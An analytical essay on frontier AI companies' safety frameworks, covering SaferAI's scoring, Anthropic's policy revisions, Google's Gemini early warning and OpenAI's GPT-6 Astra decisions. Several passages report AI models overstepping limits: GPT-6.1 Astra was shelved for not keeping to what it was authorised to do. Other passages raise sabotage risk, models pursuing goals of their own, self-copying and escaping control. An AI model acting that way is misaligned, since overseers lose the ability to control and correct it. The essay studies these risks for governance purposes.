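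The commitments contain several parts of a pass/fail standard. They define which models they cover, name a consequence for failing, and state that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But they were voluntary, and each company chose what to measure, how to measure it and where to set the threshold. A company could base a threshold on a model's capabilities, on estimates of risk, on safeguards or on how people would use the model. It could also change its approach later if it published its reasons.

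Twelve companies later published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists six others that had promised one but not published it, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither promised nor published one.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most of the early frameworks have the same structure. The company tests whether a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. If it is, the company protects the model against more skilled thieves and adds safeguards against misuse. It stops development or deployment only if these measures are not good enough.

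A standard therefore needs two thresholds, one for the model's abilities and one for its safeguards. Once a model reaches the first, the company may release it only if its safeguards meet the second. In the invented cyberattack standard, a company might have to add safeguards if a model broke into more than 25 of the 500 networks without them, and could release it once skilled testers got round the safeguards in fewer than 1% of their attempts. Companies describe the first threshold in words and mostly leave the second undefined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, found that none of the 12 frameworks set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get round them.

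The SaferAI researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Scores were especially low on risk tolerance, meaning how much risk the company is willing to accept. Every company scored below 25%, and most scored below 10%.

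| Company | Score on risk tolerance | Harm the company wants to prevent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Any probability |
| OpenAI | 16% | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Any probability |
| xAI | 13% | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Any probability, and any limit for loss of control |
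| Google DeepMind | Under 10% | "Severe harm", which it does not define | Any probability, and any criterion for risks from misaligned models |

No company combined the severity of a harm with a probability, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a company would accept a 1% chance of the disaster it named. The Seoul commitments had asked companies to define their thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including governments where appropriate, but almost all the frameworks scored zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept. They scored better for explaining how the company would decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the 12 getting at least 50%.

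The benchmark is deliberately demanding because it comes from industries with decades of practice. The researchers scored only what the companies had published, so a company with good unpublished procedures would score badly, and a company could score well without following its own framework. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results.

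A draft of xAI's framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the following month, contained none of the draft's capability thresholds. Because they had appeared only in a draft, xAI did not break a final commitment.

### Anthropic's biological threshold

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any rival had a similar framework. The policy paired each capability threshold with a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

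In October 2024, Anthropic kept its thresholds but stopped using tests specified in advance to judge whether a model was near them. Instead, it required an argument that the model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

The threshold itself was sometimes private. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes Anthropic as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for some weapons risks. The company instead kept a list of worrying abilities, which it shared only with selected organisations such as the AI Safety Institute. Secrecy may be sensible, since the list could guide an attacker, but it means the public cannot check whether a model has crossed the threshold.

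In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, to a model for the first time. These safeguards mainly protect against people with modest skills and resources who want chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but it could not tell whether they had passed them. The models did so well on quick biology tests that the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

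Anthropic added the promised safeguards even though nobody had shown that the model had crossed the threshold. In effect, it put the burden of proof on itself. This is the best evidence that a self-imposed threshold can change what a company does. Anthropic also wrote that the promise had pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers. But by Anthropic's own account the cost was reasonable, so the case does not show what it would have done if compliance had meant losing a large part of its business.

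Anthropic also made a small change to the ASL-3 security standard in the same month. The standard had covered all insiders except "highly sophisticated" ones working for a state. On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision in its log of changes to the policy. The change may have corrected a requirement that was unrealistic from the start, but it also made the standard easier to meet just when the company first had to meet it.

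### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

Another of Anthropic's thresholds, AI R&D-4, was for models that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to identify the main ways the model could cause harm by pursuing goals of its own, and explain how it had reduced those risks.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". When it launched its previous model, Anthropic had promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

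Anthropic therefore did much of what it would have had to do if the model had failed. That was cautious, but it also shows how little the formal verdict settled. Anthropic's own staff judged the model against a threshold the company had written, using evidence it called subjective, and reached the conclusion that was convenient for the company. An outside reviewer with the same evidence might have agreed, but the policy did not require Anthropic to consult one.

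### The end of the pledge to pause

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), opened by describing a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment in a form that applies regardless of what competitors do.

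Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was the ambiguity it had met in biology. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the public case. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had not acted on safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from theft, which found that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

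An argument about competition underlies these reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that what matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

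Whether a pause by one company makes the world safer depends on how the danger arises. Suppose a careful developer's model would have a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe if everyone used it, and each of two careless rivals' models would have a 0.4% chance. If the three share the market equally and risk is proportional to use, the total risk is 0.3%. If the careful developer pauses and its customers switch to the rivals, the total rises to 0.4%. But if each model adds its full risk simply by existing, perhaps because someone could steal it or because it could escape control, the total is 0.9% with all three models and 0.8% after the pause. Anthropic's argument fits the first case much better than the second, and a company deciding about its own product has a strong interest in believing that the first case applies.

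Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table gives version 3.0's wording of the two chemical and biological thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm |
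| The model significantly helps expert teams with moderate resources to make weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | A strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get round the safeguards or misuse a stolen model |

Anthropic expected to meet its own recommendation continuously for the first threshold, though it would not guarantee this. If a model crossed the second threshold, Anthropic could release it with safeguards that fell short of what it recommends for everyone. The company still uses that threshold to decide which protections to apply, but it no longer has to keep a model off the market if those protections are inadequate.

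The policy still requires delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it must match their level of protection. Neither requirement applies if one careless company is close behind, and either kind of evidence will be hard to get when rivals keep their work secret.

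Anthropic added other checks, including a requirement to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether the benefits justify them. If the overall risk from AI is high and the company relies heavily on the argument that its own share is small, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. In other cases the chief executive and one other officer still decide. The company does not have to publish a new report with each release, but it must publicly explain how any significantly more capable model changes the analysis. Readers will learn much more about the company's reasoning than they would from a pass or fail, but some of it will be published after the model is in use.

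Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. One change clarified the threshold for automated research. The original wording, about compressing two years of progress into one, could have meant doubling either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose the first. Another change gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even when the policy does not require it, but this is a statement of intent that outsiders cannot check.

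### An early warning at Google

Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels", with early warnings meant to trigger before a model reaches them. In March 2025, Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, the company reported that the model had become notably better at helping with serious cyberattacks and had passed the early warning threshold.

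The test worked as intended, and Google disclosed the result. But an early warning is not a fail, so Google could release the model without breaking its framework. Even crossing the critical level would not have had a definite consequence. For misuse, the framework lists safeguards that Google "may include".

Google later rewrote the levels. Version 2.0 of the framework had two thresholds for cyberattacks, with numerical benchmarks, which version 3.0 merged into one definition. For models that speed up AI research, version 3.0 replaced a figure of roughly twice the pace of 2020–2024 with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 2.0 named three company councils that could review decisions, while version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". The SaferAI researchers found no clear justification for these changes, which make it harder for outsiders to tell whether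 a later model has reached a threshold. The changes do not prove that Google had become less careful, and there is no evidence that the Gemini result prompted them.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's framework has two levels for each type of danger. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one at the "Critical" level could open up new ones. In the version SaferAI assessed, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level. It described in detail how it would protect a High model from theft, but didn't give the same detail for a Critical one.

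On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named it its first Critical model. The rollout began two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

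Astra would have failed a strict limit on capability. Whether it should have passed a limit on the remaining risk depends on how well the restrictions work. A defender of OpenAI could say the framework worked as intended, because the company noticed the danger, slowed down, and kept the dangerous abilities away from most users. A critic could answer that the company had promised to halt, had not said in advance what would end the halt, and then decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough. The framework does not settle the dispute because it does not specify how effective safeguards must be.

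The framework also gives the final decision to people responsible for OpenAI's commercial success. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without the group and are responsible for accepting any remaining risk. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. That is more oversight than most of the frameworks provide, though all of it is inside the company.

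OpenAI was stricter with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model to the public in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The version of OpenAI's framework that SaferAI studied set no measurable limit for this kind of failure. It only described how a safe model should behave, for example that it should not be capable of carrying out dangerous tasks on its own.

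The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was therefore closer to case-by-case judgement than to a failed test. It weakens the claim that only a fixed threshold can make a company hold back a finished product. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it gave up less by withholding an improved version than it would have by withholding its only leading model. Case-by-case judgement would also leave OpenAI free to release the next model with a similar fault.

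### How the decisions compare

The table sets out the five decisions from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Decision | Was the line fixed beforehand? | Did the evidence settle which side the model was on? | Who decided? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic applies ASL-3, May 2025 | In words, with a late change to the security standard | No | The company | The promised safeguards |
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Yes, partly in numbers | It passed the early warning | The company | Release, which the framework allowed |
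| Anthropic clears Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | In words | Only with subjective assessments | The company | Release, with a risk report that the threshold did not require |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | In words for ability, not for safeguards | Not in August, but OpenAI classified it as Critical in September | The company | A partial pause, then release with restrictions |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No measurable line | The tests were bad enough to convince OpenAI | The company | No public release |

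Companies did not always interpret unclear evidence in their own favour. Anthropic added safeguards when it was unsure, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra before it had decided how dangerous the model was. However, the table covers only decisions that companies announced or journalists discovered, so it would not include a case where a developer quietly decided that a worrying result did not count.

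Companies did not use a published numerical cutoff to decide any of the five cases. Nobody has yet tried a true pass/fail standard on a dangerous capability, so the cases are weak evidence about how one would work. They are stronger evidence about thresholds defined in words, because a company can almost always describe a borderline model as close to such a threshold but not over it.

### Learning or moving the line

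People drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum that defends the change, argues that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself in advance.

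The older text contained a clause under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous abilities without them. The company would then have acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Someone who read only the opening summary would have thought the pledge had no exceptions.

Some earlier revisions look like honest attempts to learn from experience. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and found that its methods could not show the safety margin it had promised, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. It disclosed both failures, then dropped the fixed margin and extended the interval between tests from three months to six because rushed tests were worse. It also downgraded the threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, after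 concluding that the level it had chosen did not warrant ASL-3. The same revision added a new threshold for automated AI research.

The other reading is that a threshold does not bind a company that can move it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. In thezvi's view, a Wall Street Journal headline about Anthropic dialling back its commitments left a lot out but did not seem wrong. Other companies also have less reason to make burdensome promises if the company best known for making them has withdrawn its own.

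The reasons a company gives for a change help distinguish the two readings. New knowledge about a risk, or about how to measure it, can justify moving a threshold. Anthropic gained such knowledge from its difficulty with biology, but that does not explain why it dropped the pledge to pause, because it had already handled the same ambiguity by adding safeguards when in doubt. The argument about competitors explains the decision much better. That argument may be correct, but it concerns the disadvantage of keeping the promise, and a fixed standard is meant to hold even when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage.

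Timing also matters, because a company that changes a threshold well before any model is near it cannot be doing so to get a particular model through. Anthropic changed its pledge before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, and published its reasons at length, which counts in its favour. But it made the change two weeks after admitting that it could barely rule out that a model had reached one of its thresholds, so it may have been close to facing that choice.

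Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the limits of promises by a single company. In version 3.0 it wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations would probably be for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, decide which must make a safety argument, and judge whether each argument was adequate. Review would be case by case, with no fixed pass line, but the company that wants to release the model would no longer make the final decision.
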